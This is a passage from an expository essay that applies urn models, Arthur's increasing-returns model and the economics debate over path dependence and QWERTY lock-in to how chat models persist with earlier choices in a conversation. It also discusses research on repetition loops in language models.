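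A short record is poor evidence of which rule produced it. Ten draws in a row have the same colour in about 60% of runs with squared feedback and 18% of runs with a Pólya urn, compared with 0.2% for a fair coin. But a coin with a fixed 95% chance of heads also gives ten heads in a row about 60% of the time. Similarly, squared feedback would often produce ten monthly tables in one conversation, but so would a strong preference for months without any feedback.

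When the power is above 1, a lead late in the process is very secure. Oliveira (2018), in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*, showed that if a colour has more than half of a large number of balls, its share will almost certainly never fall much below its current level. But the losing colour can collect many balls before it stops receiving them, so one colour can still take over after a long period in which both gained balls.

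### Arthur's model of competing technologies

Urn models begin with a rule for probabilities, whereas the economist W. Brian Arthur began with people choosing what was best for them. His 1989 article became a standard reference on increasing returns. Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, credits the article with showing that markets choose the best technology only under certain conditions.

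The model already appears in a working paper, Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). People arrive one at a time, choose technology A or technology B, and keep it. Half are of type R, who prefer A when nobody has adopted either, and half are of type S, who prefer B. Each adoption makes a technology more valuable to later adopters, for example because experience with it leads to improvements. Write n_A and n_B for the numbers who have already chosen each one. With invented figures, the payoffs might be:

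| Type of adopter | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R | 10 + n_A | 5.5 + n_B |
| S | 7 + n_A | 9.5 + n_B |

Let d = n_A − n_B be A's lead. An R adopter chooses A unless 5.5 + n_B > 10 + n_A, that is, unless d < −4.5. An S adopter chooses B unless d > 2.5. Between these thresholds, everyone follows their own preference. Since the two types are equally common and arrive in random order, each adoption is equally likely to raise or lower d by one.

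This random walk ends when d reaches 3, where even S adopters choose A, or −5, where even R adopters choose B. After that, the leader's advantage can only grow. A fair walk starting from zero reaches 3 before −5 with probability 5/8, and takes 15 adoptions on average to reach either. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* derives the thresholds for any payoffs. The size of each threshold is the strength of a type's natural preference divided by the gain from one more adopter, so stronger increasing returns bring lock-in closer.

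An observer who knew every payoff but not the order of arrival could predict that one technology would win, but not which one. Arthur calls the details this observer lacks "historical small events".

The winning technology may not be the better one. Suppose everyone has the same preferences, and A is worth 10 + n_A to a new adopter while B is worth 8 + 3n_B, where n_A and n_B are the numbers of previous adopters. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone after. The eleventh adopter gets 20 from A. B would be worth 38 if the first ten had chosen it, but with no users it is worth only 8. Each person chose the better option available at the time. A subsidy of just over 2 would have persuaded the first adopter to choose B, but the eleventh would need more than 12. Economists dispute whether real cases such as the QWERTY keyboard fit this pattern.

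Lock-in also depends on the returns continuing to rise. If adoption made a technology less attractive, perhaps by driving up the price of its materials, people would switch to whichever was behind and the market would stay close to an even split. Arthur also considers gains that level off. If earlier adoptions could add at most 2 to any payoff in the table above, B could never offer an R adopter more than 7.5, which is less than the 10 that A offers with no other users. S adopters would never switch either, so both technologies would survive.

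In Arthur's model, earlier choices have no effect on the next person's choice until one option's lead crosses a threshold, after which they decide it completely. In the Pólya urn, every draw changes the odds a little. A lead of three is decisive in the example above whether five people or 5,000 have adopted, but in an urn of 5,000 balls it barely affects the next draw. Kattuman and Lewis (2007), in *A Diagnostic for Lock-in*, favour the linear urn as the more cautious model, partly because markets with one large firm and several smaller ones seem more common than strict monopolies.

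### Draws and replies

An urn can represent a conversation in which each reply uses one of two options, such as a monthly or a weekly budget. The colours are the options, and each draw is a reply. Returning the ball with another of its colour corresponds to adding the reply to the conversation history. The starting balls represent everything that influences the first reply, including the user's opening message and the tendencies the model acquired in training.

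The number of starting balls matters as well as their proportions. Suppose the model has a 0.7 chance of making its first table monthly. An urn with seven monthly balls and three weekly ones gives that chance, but so does one with 0.7 of a monthly ball and 0.3 of a weekly one (the mathematics allows fractions). After one monthly reply, the chance of another is 8/11 (about 0.73) in the first urn and 1.7/2 (0.85) in the second. Two models could have the same chances for a first reply but differ greatly in how strongly that reply affects later ones.

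In Arthur's model, each user message corresponds to an arriving adopter. A message about rent suits a monthly table, and one about a Friday payday suits a weekly one. Early in the conversation, each message gets the layout it suits. After enough monthly replies, even the message about payday gets a monthly answer. Arthur's model resembles the spreadsheet conversation more closely than the urn does because it includes the user's changing requests. Chance enters Arthur's model through the random arrival of adopters, whereas it enters the urn model through the draws. If an experimenter fixes the user's messages, the arrivals are no longer random, and runs can differ only through the sampling of the language model's replies.

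One weakness of the comparison is that it is unclear how much text counts as one ball. A monthly table with twelve month names and perhaps forty formulas could count as one draw, as twelve, or as hundreds if each token is a draw. The choice affects the predictions, because the more balls each reply adds, the fewer replies it takes before further ones make little difference. An experimenter would have to estimate from data how many balls a reply adds.

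Users also add text of their own, and its influence can change with age. *Lost with a Map* (2026) reports an experiment in which a conversation gave a value and later updated it. Masking each value's original mention separately showed how much that mention affected the model's preference between the two values. When the update arrived, the new mention had the stronger effect in all eight models. Four turns later, the old mention had the stronger effect in four models, and there was no clear difference in the other four. The old value continued to have an effect, as a ball does when it stays in an urn, but the relative influence of the two mentions changed over time, whereas balls in an urn count equally regardless of age.

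A single urn function may also be too simple for a conversation whose subject changes. The chance of a monthly table depends on the latest question as well as the earlier tables. Requests for an annual summary and for Friday's spending money would have different urn functions, so an experimenter should measure the function separately for each type of request.

A deeper difference is that adoption makes a technology more valuable in Arthur's model, whereas drawing a colour from the urn only makes that colour more probable. In a conversation, a statement can also become more probable without becoming more valuable. If a model writes that $600 a week comes to $2,400 a month, repeating the figure may make it more likely to appear again, but it remains wrong. The monthly layout, by contrast, becomes more valuable with use. By the tenth turn, formulas depend on it, the user knows where to find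 things, and rebuilding the sheet could introduce errors, so keeping the months may be the better decision even if weeks would have been better at the start.

An experiment could separate the effect of repetition from the effect of dependent work. One set of conversation histories would repeat an assumption several times with nothing built on it, while another would state it once and then build many formulas on it. If repetition alone makes the model more likely to keep the assumption, earlier text is making the option more probable without making it more useful. If only dependent work does, the model may be responding to the real effort of switching, as Arthur's adopters respond to real returns. Unlike those adopters, who keep what they chose, a chat model can replace the entire spreadsheet in any reply.

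### Predictions for conversations

The predictions below are for repeated runs with the same model and settings. Unless otherwise noted, the options are assumed to be comparable and the user's messages fixed.

1. Reruns end in different lasting states. If an experimenter runs the same messages many times, some runs should keep a monthly table and others a weekly one, and the two groups should stay apart as the conversation continues. If every run drifts towards months, a fixed tendency is a better explanation. The messages must make sense with either layout, or the script itself will push the runs together.

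2. Counts matter and order does not. Three monthly replies and one weekly reply should give the same odds for the fifth reply in whatever order they appear. This holds for every urn function, but it is weaker than exchangeability. Hill and colleagues proved that the only exchangeable urn processes are Pólya urns, independent draws with a fixed chance, and processes that repeat their first draw forever. With squared feedback, for example, red, red, black has probability 0.04 and black, red, red has probability 0.05. The test should therefore plant the same replies in different orders and compare the next reply, instead of counting how often each order occurs naturally.

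3. Early changes matter most when the model rewrites everything after them. Switching the first reply from monthly to weekly should affect the final layout more than switching the tenth. For an urn with N starting balls, changing reply k shifts the expected final share by 1/(N + k). If the later replies stay as they were, the position of the changed reply should make no difference to the next one.

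4. Later evidence moves the state less. Suppose a user's remark about payday has the weight of one weekly ball. With three monthly balls and one weekly ball, it lowers the chance of a monthly reply from 0.75 to 0.60. With thirty and ten, it lowers the chance only to 0.73. A sound reasoner who had gathered a lot of evidence for months would also move less, so the useful test is to lengthen the history with the model's own replies alone, without any sign that the user has accepted them.

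5. Deleting the model's replies restores the earlier odds. Removing the added balls leaves the original urn, so the next reply should depend only on the user's messages and the model's starting tendencies. Huang and colleagues found that deleting earlier replies partly recovered performance in multi-turn maths, which is compatible with this but doesn't show that the original odds returned. Users' later messages may also refer to the deleted work and so preserve some of its influence. Lipowska and Lipowski (2018), in *Emergence of linguistic conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, used a similar reset in simulations of agents agreeing on words. After many rounds the agents' preferences were almost impossible to shift, so they occasionally replaced an agent with a new one that had no preference.

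6. The steepness of the response decides whether one option takes over. An experimenter can plant histories with different shares of monthly replies and measure the chance that the next reply is monthly. If the curve crosses the diagonal only once, at an even split and with a slope below 1, conversations should return to a mixture. A slope above 1 at that point should lead to two lasting outcomes, one mostly monthly and one mostly weekly. A curve that follows the diagonal would allow any mixture to last. For a complete takeover, the chance of the losing option must also fall fast enough, as replies accumulate, that it eventually stops appearing.

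## What counts as lock-in: definitions, critics and replies

A conversation can depend on its history without being locked in. The next budget table might depend on how many monthly tables came before it, or only on the latest one, and either influence may fade until all conversations end up alike. *Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) defines these possibilities separately and illustrates each with a simple urn model. Page thought "path dependence" had become a trendy way to say that history matters and no longer helped anyone analyse a case.

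### Ways for the past to matter

| Kind of dependence | What sets the odds of the next outcome | Example from a budget conversation |
|---|---|---|
| State | Which of a fixed, finite number of states the process is in | The model looks only at whether the current sheet is monthly or weekly |
| "Phat" (an anagram of "path") | Which outcomes occurred and how often, in any order | The model responds to the number of monthly and weekly tables so far |
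| Path | The outcomes and their order | A weekly table that replaced a monthly one has a different effect from a monthly table that replaced a weekly one |
| Early path | Only the outcomes up to some point | The layouts of the first three replies decide all later ones |
| Recent path | Only the last few outcomes | The product passes only the last four turns to the model |

Any process becomes state-dependent if its whole history counts as the state, so Page requires a fixed number of states. Without that requirement, every chat model would count as state-dependent and the label would be uninformative.

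The Pólya urn is only phat-dependent, because its future depends just on the number of balls of each colour. By Page's definition, then, the standard model of path dependence isn't path dependent. The economic historian Paul David, who made the term popular, defines it differently. His *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (2000) calls a random process path dependent if its long-run distribution of outcomes depends on its own history. The Pólya urn meets this definition, since separate runs settle at different shares. An experiment on conversations can easily show that order matters, which is Page's test, without showing that different endings are possible, which is David's, or the reverse.

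Order probably matters in most conversations, because people correct things. A user who rejects a monthly table and accepts a weekly one has seen the same two tables as a user who did the reverse, but the two users want different things next. Page also describes an urn in which order matters. It starts with one ball of each colour, and successive draws add 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16 balls of the colour drawn. If the draws are monthly, weekly, monthly, monthly, weekly, the urn ends up with 14 monthly balls and 19 weekly ones, and no other sequence gives those numbers. Each draw adds one more ball than all the earlier draws put together, so the latest choice always has the most influence, which is closer to how a correction works than Pólya's rule is.

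A process can depend on both its early and its recent history. Page describes an urn of ten balls, five of each of two colours. Each draw adds a ball of the colour drawn, and the oldest ball is then thrown away, so the urn holds only the ten most recent balls. Eventually all ten are the same colour, and the other colour can't return. A model whose context contains only the last few replies could get stuck in the same way if it only copied them. Evidence that a model has a short memory therefore doesn't rule out lock-in.

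### Influence that fades

Page's most useful distinction for this subject is between outcomes and equilibria, by which he means long-run distributions of outcomes. In his Balancing Process, drawing a ball of one colour adds a ball of the other colour to the urn. Every draw changes the odds of the next, but the urn always returns to an even split. A model that tended to vary its layouts would behave the same way. Whether it used a table would depend on its earlier replies, but after enough turns, about half the replies in every conversation would contain tables.

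Showing that an earlier reply affected a later one is therefore much easier than showing lock-in. Page makes this point with a standard result, the Ergodic Theorem. If a process has finitely many states, follows a rule that never changes, and can get from any state to any other, however unlikely the route, then it has only one long-run distribution, regardless of where it started.

Taken literally, the theorem seems to rule out lock-in for a chat model. The context window is finite, so it can hold only finitely many texts. The weights don't change. Softmax gives every token some chance, so the model could in principle write a weekly table after any number of monthly ones. Suppose also that old text drops out of the window as new text arrives and that the user's requests keep varying in the same way. The first reply would then have no effect on the very long run. (Some programs never draw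 the least likely tokens, which might close off some routes.)

But the long run may be too long to matter, as Page admits for processes with a huge number of states. If the model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of abandoning the monthly table at each turn, it would still be using it after 20 turns in 98% of conversations. For practical purposes, the model would be locked in. For conversations, "does not leave on its own" therefore has to mean "does not leave within the length of a real conversation", and an experimenter should state that length in advance.

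### Increasing returns and path dependence

People often treat increasing returns and path dependence as the same thing. Page shows with two more urns that neither implies the other.

The process starts with one weekly ball and two monthly balls. A weekly draw adds one ball of each kind, which raises the chance of another weekly draw from 1/3 to 2/5. A monthly draw adds only monthly balls, two the first time and more as the process goes on. If the first draw is monthly, the chance of another rises from 2/3 to 4/5. Both options have increasing returns, but monthly wins every time because its returns are so much larger. Page thinks petrol cars may have beaten electric ones in this way. Electric cars sold better at first, but petrol was much easier to supply to a mostly rural population, and Page guesses that petrol would win nearly every time if history were rerun.

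If an experimenter found that a model's monthly tables made further monthly tables more likely, the process could be of this kind. The reinforcement would be real, but the ending would be the same whatever the first reply contained.

The other urn has four colours, which could stand for monthly tables, monthly summaries, weekly tables and weekly summaries, with one ball of each. Drawing a table adds a summary of the same period, and drawing a summary adds a table. After a monthly table, the chance of another monthly table falls from 1/4 to 1/5, which makes sense because nobody needs the same table twice in a row. But the chance of something monthly rises from 1/2 to 3/5. If we ignore the difference between tables and summaries, this is a Pólya urn, and it can settle at any mixture of monthly and weekly replies. No single kind of reply has increasing returns, yet the history still decides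 the long-run mixture, an effect that a researcher who counted only exact repetitions would miss.

Page also argues that the way one option crowds out another matters most. For example, five people might be offered two keyboards that cost $5 each. Before anyone buys, the first person values either keyboard at $2, the second at $4, and so on up to $10. If each sale makes that keyboard worth $2 more to everyone and has no effect on the other, all five people eventually buy both, whatever the order of the offers. If each sale instead makes the rival keyboard worth $2 less, one order of offers ends with three sales of the first keyboard and none of the second, while another ends with one sale of the first and two of the second.

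This is hard to see in an urn because shares must add up to one, so a gain for one colour is automatically a loss for the other. Conversations need not work that way. A spreadsheet normally has one main layout, so a monthly table takes the place a weekly one would have had. But if the user asked the model to keep both versions up to date, more work on the monthly sheet might not harm the weekly one. If entrenchment disappeared under that instruction, competition for a single place would be a large part of the cause.

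### The QWERTY dispute

The best-known case of supposed lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced the layout to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who spent six years improving an early typewriter. The typebars, the metal arms that struck the paper, tended to jam when a typist hit keys in quick succession. Sholes rearranged the keys to reduce the jams, and the gunmaker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs without typebars were already appearing.

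David attributes QWERTY's lock-in to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and was taught from the start on Remington's QWERTY layout. Employers wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout most employers had. Retraining typists was expensive and changing the key order on new machines was cheap, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists already knew. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY too. David compared this process to an urn with unbounded increasing returns, in which one colour eventually takes over.

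David went further and said that the market had settled on "the wrong system". August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey had patented another layout in 1932. David reported that in US Navy experiments of the 1940s, typists who switched to it sped up enough to repay the cost of retraining within ten days. The story spread widely, and Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) collected examples from the press. One was a claim in *Fortune* that QWERTY was meant to slow typists down, although David had said only that Sholes wanted to stop the jams.

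In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis call the QWERTY case "highly problematic" and refer to their earlier critique of it. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, reports from that critique that three ergonomic studies had found typing on Dvorak to be 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% faster. Liebowitz and Margolis considered this no clear advantage.

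These figures are hard to reconcile with the Navy's. Ten working days are about 80 hours, and a 5% gain over 80 hours saves four hours, so retraining could take no more than half a day if typists were to recover the time that quickly. If retraining took 100 hours, a trained typist would need 2,000 hours of typing, or about a year of full-time work, to recover them, and could reasonably decide not to switch.

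Beginners have no old skill to lose, though, so even a small advantage should matter to them. Kay similarly argues that, in the market as a whole, a standard that was 2% to 6% better would normally be expected to beat its rival unless something stood in the way. David had named compatibility, economies of scale and the cost of retraining as the obstacles. The ergonomic studies therefore weaken the claim that QWERTY was a costly mistake, but they do little to undermine the claim that its early lead kept it in place.

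One sceptic, the economist Deirdre McCloskey, had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to switch keyboards if another was really better. In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, David (1999) called this test circular because it measures what is profitable for one firm in a world that QWERTY has already shaped, when the question is whether everyone would have been better off on a different path. He added that where a product gains value from having other users, economic theory gives no reason to presume that the market picks the best one, so the sceptics should have to show that it did.

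This reply defends the theory better than it defends the example. In 1985 David said that the market chose wrongly. That claim needed evidence, whoever bears the burden of proof in general, and the strongest he offered was the Navy result. By 1999 he regarded the keyboard as a minor illustration that had already received too much attention. That seems fair, but it leaves his original claim without much support.

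### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis divide path dependence into three degrees according to how much harm it does. First-degree path dependence does no harm. They give the example of someone who parts their hair on the left one day for no reason and keeps doing it for life. In the budget conversation, the model might happen to put the totals at the top of the sheet and leave them there.

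In second-degree path dependence, people regret the outcome, but nobody could have known better when they made the choice. For example, a user who is paid monthly asks for a monthly budget spreadsheet, then six weeks later takes a job with weekly pay. The spreadsheet is now awkward to use, but it was the right one to build at the time.

The third degree is an error that people could have recognised and corrected with acceptable effort or expense, then or now, and that persists anyway. For example, a user mentions weekly pay in the opening message, gets a monthly table, and keeps working with it although a rebuild would take a minute. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that only this third degree, which we can call remediable error, counts as a market failure. The other two are ordinary consequences of things lasting and people being unable to see the future.

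They also think remediable error is rare. Their main example comes from Arthur's work on competing technologies. The first adopter would get 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, but B's returns grow faster. If all adopters receive the payoff for the final number of users, B is better once there are more than 30. People who knew this and expected a large market would choose B from the start.

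If instead each adopter keeps the payoff available on the day of adoption, nobody wants to go first, but someone who owned B could pay people to adopt it early. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that with 100 expected adopters, an owner of B could profitably spend up to 2,090 on such payments and an owner of A only 1,450, so B should win the bidding. For A to win and last as a remediable error, someone must know that B is better and fail to profit from that knowledge, while the adopters know only their own immediate payoffs.

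David's objections in 2000 begin with the classification itself. Whether a process has several possible outcomes is a separate question from whether its outcome is good, so a process can depend on its history and still reach an efficient result. David uses "lock-in" to mean only that a system has entered a region, possibly the best one available, that it can't leave without some outside force.

The premise about ignorance is also open to question. It is reasonable not to blame people for lacking information that nobody had, but Liebowitz and Margolis also count information that someone "could obtain", and a lot can be obtained in a conversation. When the user's first message doesn't specify months or weeks, the model can ask the user, who knows, in one short message. The monthly table then looks like a remediable error from the beginning. David similarly advises governments to delay hard-to-reverse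 commitments until they know more.

Liebowitz and Margolis also define remediable error so narrowly that almost nothing qualifies. If people stay with an inferior standard because organising a switch would cost too much, they say that the switch was never feasible, so staying is efficient. David points out that this leaves only cases in which everyone could gain, even after the full cost of switching, yet nobody switches. Rational people would not stay in that position for long. The rarity of remediable error is therefore only partly a finding about markets, because it also follows from the definition.

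Counting only errors that are still worth correcting also ignores the money already spent on living with them. David calls the usual response to a bad standard "path-constrained melioration", which means making improvements within the limits set by earlier choices. He mentions the work firms did on old software before the year 2000. Each repair may be sensible at the time, but together the repairs can cost much more than a better start would have.

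The budget conversation shows how this happens. Suppose rebuilding the sheet in weeks takes five minutes and each patch to the monthly sheet takes three (the figures are invented). Whenever the user asks about weekly spending, a patch is quicker. After five such questions, the user has spent 15 minutes on patches to avoid a five-minute rebuild. Patching was not obviously wrong at any single turn, unless the user could tell that more such questions were coming. An experimenter looking for one clear mistake would find none, so it is better to measure the total time spent over the whole conversation.

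The economist Oliver Williamson came up with the idea of testing for remediability. David complains that Liebowitz and Margolis left out Williamson's distinction between remedies that private parties can arrange and those that need public action. A similar distinction roughly applies to chat products. The user can ask for a new table, but only the developer can change how the product stores old replies or train the model to ask about pay periods.

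### What would count as evidence

Vergne and Durand (2010), in *The Missing Link Between the Theory and Empirics of Path Dependence*, object that it is unclear how to support a claim of path dependence with evidence, or how path dependence differs from increasing returns alone. They recommend fewer historical case studies and more controlled research, such as experiments and simulations. A historical case happened only once, so a historian who finds that QWERTY led early and later won can rarely rule out other reasons for its success.

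Kay's work on the keyboard shows that much can remain uncertain even about a well-studied case. All seven letters of "typewriter" are in the top row of letters. According to an old story, Sholes's team put them there so that salesmen could type the word quickly. Kay calculated that random placement would put them there about once in 5,000 tries. Pure chance is therefore very unlikely, but the calculation is weaker support for the salesmen's story, because people noticed the word only after seeing the layout and the designers were moving letters for other reasons anyway.

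Kay concluded in 2011 that QWERTY was path dependent and also close to the best solution to the jamming problem that its designers could have found in 1873. In a later paper, *QWERTY and the search for optimality*, Kay argues that the layout was a creative design and part of a highly efficient system, not an accident of history. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, link the design to an intellectual property strategy. If this is right, rerunning history from the same starting point would produce QWERTY again.

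David partly answers this by using "historical accident" to mean a choice made for reasons that had nothing to do with its later consequences. The choice need not be irrational or random. Sholes could have solved the jamming problem brilliantly and still have left later typists with a layout chosen for machines they no longer used. But if every rerun of history would produce QWERTY, it is hard to argue that it was one of several possible outcomes. The keyboard would have persisted because of a strong initial cause and high switching costs.

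The same problem arises when a model starts with a monthly table in all of 100 reruns. Only planting a weekly table in its place can show whether the model would also have kept using weeks. If it does, the conversation has two stable endings, and the model's training determines which one it normally reaches.

In Liebowitz and Margolis's history of video recorders, a clear advantage in quality overcame an early lead. Sony's Betamax went on sale in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. RCA began selling VHS machines with four hours of recording time in the summer of 1977, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. Buyers wanted to record films and football games, and the larger VHS cassette held more tape. The case doesn't show that a lead never matters, because the two formats were otherwise very similar and VHS may later have benefited from a lead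 of its own.

Laboratory evidence is also unfavourable to lock-in. *Battle of the Keys* (2021), a post on the history blog Jane Takes On History, reports that the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran experiments in 2009 to see how often market participants would stay with an inferior product. They found no cases, and concluded that the danger lay "more in the minds of theorists than in the reality of the marketplace". This result should lower estimates of how easily people get stuck. It applies less well to thousands of strangers who bought equipment over several decades, since a few people in a laboratory can coordinate far more easily. It is also weak evidence about language models, whose replies need not follow from any comparison of payoffs.

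Some economists doubt that lock-in is a clear enough idea to test. Cantner and Vannuccini (2016), in *Innovation and Lock-in*, note that Page lists lock-in among the causes of path dependence, whereas Arthur and David treat it as a result. They also doubt that it is inescapable. In their model, an option's lead helps it grow, but each option can also improve independently, with diminishing returns. Under some conditions, the market moves away from monopoly again. A conversation could escape similarly if new information made the weekly layout much more useful than before. A test that never gave the model such information would make lock-in look more permanent than it is.

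### Applying the criteria to a conversation

The obstacles David described for typists are mostly absent from a chat. No typist could change the standard alone, because employers had bought QWERTY machines and other typists had learned to use them. A person working on a private budget can switch alone, and, like Liebowitz and Margolis's owner, both does the work of switching and gets the benefit. The user can ask for a weekly table in the same chat or start a new chat, usually in a few seconds. By Liebowitz and Margolis's criterion, a conversation should be one of the least likely places to find a lasting remediable error.

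That conclusion depends on the user noticing the problem. A user can easily see a monthly layout but may never check the mistaken $2,400 for monthly pay, and so may see no reason to open a new chat. Li and colleagues' history edits rescued failed conversations but also spoiled some good ones, so restarting is a good remedy only if the user can tell whether the conversation has failed.

Staying is a remediable error only if switching would also lose the user little work. Suppose the monthly sheet takes an extra two minutes a week, which adds up to an hour over the 30 weeks the user still needs it. If a new chat can rebuild the sheet in 15 minutes, the user should switch, so staying is a remediable error. If switching would mean spending two hours re-entering old transactions, staying is the better choice, even if the user regrets the first table. Pasting the old sheet into the new chat avoids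 the retyping but also carries over the monthly layout.

Whether a conversation is locked in can also depend on what we count as part of the process. If the process is only the model answering a fixed script of messages, a complaint from the user is an outside force in David's sense, and the model may be locked in until one arrives. If the process includes the user, a complaint is one way the conversation can leave that state on its own, so the same chat might not be locked in. Experiments with scripted messages can only support claims about lock-in under the first definition of the process.

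Within that limit, conversations allow the tests that economic history can't provide. David says a case for path dependence has to show two things about a point where history could have branched. First, several distinct paths were open, each stable enough that small disturbances would not soon lead back to a common ending. Second, whatever selected the path was not a deliberate choice of the result, or at least not one that gave much weight to the consequences that interest us now.

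To check the first condition, an experimenter could plant different layouts in copies of a conversation, send each copy a single request that suits the other layout, and see whether it then returns to its planted layout. The second condition is easier to check here than it was for Sholes, because the experimenter doesn't have to reconstruct anyone's motives. If identical reruns begin with different layouts, the random draw caused the difference.

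Testing for remediable error requires real users and a task for which the better layout is known. Every user would inherit a conversation built on the worse layout. One group would get no warning, a second would be told of the problem, and a third would also get a tool that moves their data into a new chat without the old layout. If the warning alone made many more people switch, ignorance was the main obstacle. If people switched only when they had the tool, they were protecting their work. If people with both still kept the worse layout, although switching would have saved them time, that would be the kind of error that Liebowitz and Margolis thought should hardly ever last.

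## Repetition loops

Language models sometimes write the same sentence repeatedly until they reach a length limit. This resembles a Pólya urn more closely than any other way a model can respond to its own earlier output. Each copy of the sentence is a ball in the urn, and writing another copy adds a ball. An experimenter can read the chance of the next copy directly from the model's probabilities. Feedback is also easier to isolate here than in a conversation because no user interrupts with a new request.

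### The self-reinforcement effect

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how the probability of a repeated sentence changes as copies accumulate. Their model had 750 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, so the exact figures are only of historical interest. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words, and repeated each one 100 times. For each copy, they recorded the average probability the model gave to the sentence's tokens. With "I love oranges", for instance, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love".

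A single earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. The average probability kept rising with further copies until it levelled off. Xu and colleagues called this the self-reinforcement effect. It was stronger for sentences to which the model already gave a high probability. Their probability rose faster and came close to its ceiling within a few copies.

Part of the reason may be arithmetic. The log-odds of an event are the natural logarithm of the ratio of its chance of happening to its chance of not happening. Suppose each copy adds 1 to a token's log-odds. After three copies, a token that started at 20% is at 83%, while one that started at 0.1% is only at 2%. The increase in log-odds is the same, but only the likelier token looks strongly reinforced. A model that always picks the likeliest token produces sentences with high starting probabilities,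 and Xu and colleagues concluded that such text is especially prone to repetition.

If that arithmetic is right, unlikely sentences should become as probable as likely ones when each copy raises the probability more or there are more copies. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that they do in larger models, which are also dated now. After ten copies, even strings of random words had a probability close to one. Yan, Xu and colleagues suggest that this differs from the earlier result because the models were larger and trained on much more data.

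Yan and colleagues also showed that the loop can form when only part of a sentence repeats. They kept two tokens the same in every copy and replaced the others with random ones. A few repetitions raised the probability of the second token from about 0 to 0.4 when the two were adjacent, and to about 0.2 when other tokens separated them. The distance between them made little difference. Repeating a fixed phrase such as "Answer:" can therefore raise the probability of whatever usually follows it.

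The training data probably explains much of this. In 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, Yan and colleagues found that the more often a word had already appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to appear again. An article about budgets, for example, keeps using the word "budget". Franchini notes that one standard statistical model of documents becomes an exact Pólya urn if we divide the vocabulary into two groups. A network that learns to predict such text should learn something like the urn's rule. But people rarely repeat whole sentences back to back. In the Wikipedia text that Xu and colleagues used, this happens in about 0.02% of cases. So the model seems to apply a sensible rule about words to whole sentences, where it no longer holds.

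### Loops with the same text and different causes

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, found that a language model can repeat itself for more than one reason, whereas a colour keeps coming up in an urn for only one. They gave Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, the openings of 16,000 sentences and had it always choose the most likely next token. It fell into a loop 82% of the time. They then gave the model two copies of each looping passage, without the text that had originally led up to it, and the model continued the same loop.

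The model's internal activity differed between the two cases. After natural text, its confidence was high from the first repetition, and many of its attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, each contributed a little. After bare copies, its confidence started low and became high around the second repetition, and a few heads contributed most. Some heads were active in both cases. The difference in early confidence is partly due to the design, because Mahaut and Franzon kept only the natural openings that led into loops, but this doesn't explain why different heads were involved.

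The two kinds of loop also responded differently when the program drew tokens at random. With several copies already in the prompt, loops that began from bare copies mostly kept the same words, while loops that began from natural text often continued with different words. The urn's colours are fixed, so it has no equivalent of a loop that continues while its content changes.

Speech models provide a more direct test of feedback. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026) studied Moshi and PersonaPlex, two models that listen and speak at the same time. They inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, into each model's recent output and counted how often it recurred over the next 20 seconds. More insertions led to more recurrences in both models. Inserting the word resembles adding balls to an urn by hand, and it rules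 out the explanation that the model was going to say "purple" anyway.

Reinforcement was only part of the cause of the loops. Moshi fell into repetition in 65% of test conversations lasting up to an hour, and a penalty on recently used words reduced that to zero. Moshi also drops the oldest part of its stored context as new material arrives. When Kim and colleagues made it keep the very first entry, repetition fell from 65% to 10%, even though this change did not involve repeated words. They had expected it to prevent the gibberish that Moshi also produced, which it did. A fault in the model's memory had apparently made repetition more likely, and reinforcement then kept the loops going.

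### One clause later

All of these experiments measure what comes directly after repeated text. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, repeated a single noun up to 30 times and measured its probability in two places. Directly after the copies, the probability rose and then levelled off by about 20 copies, as an urn model would predict. When a new sentence such as "The word I keep thinking about is" followed the copies, the probability usually rose and then fell. In Qwen2.5-14B, it peaked at 22% with three copies and fell to 6.5% with 30.

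Wang reports a fall in all 13 models tested, but the measure behind that count is biased. It subtracts a word's probability at 30 copies from its highest probability at any number of copies, including 30. The result can never be negative, so random variation alone would give every model a positive average. The average curves, which are better evidence, turned down before 30 copies in 12 of the 13 models, although some declines were small. Wang measured the rise directly after the copies in only three models.

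A loss of attention to the copies doesn't seem to explain the fall. In three of the four models that Wang examined internally, the new sentence's total attention to the repeated block increased as the block grew. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the block's share of attention rose from 0.11 with three copies to 0.47 with 30. The probability fell even when the new sentence called for the repeated word. Wang didn't establish the cause. Thirty copies of one noun make very odd text, and a model may have learned that a normal sentence after such a string is usually about something else.

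The same 30 copies make the word more likely in one place and less likely in another, which is hard to explain with any model that describes the conversation history with a single urn function. In a chat, the user's message separates one reply from the next, so a new reply is in some ways more like Wang's second position than the first. But every reply also follows the same marker for the start of the model's turn, which could work like the repeated "Answer:" in Yan and colleagues' experiments.

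### From repeated words to repeated behaviour

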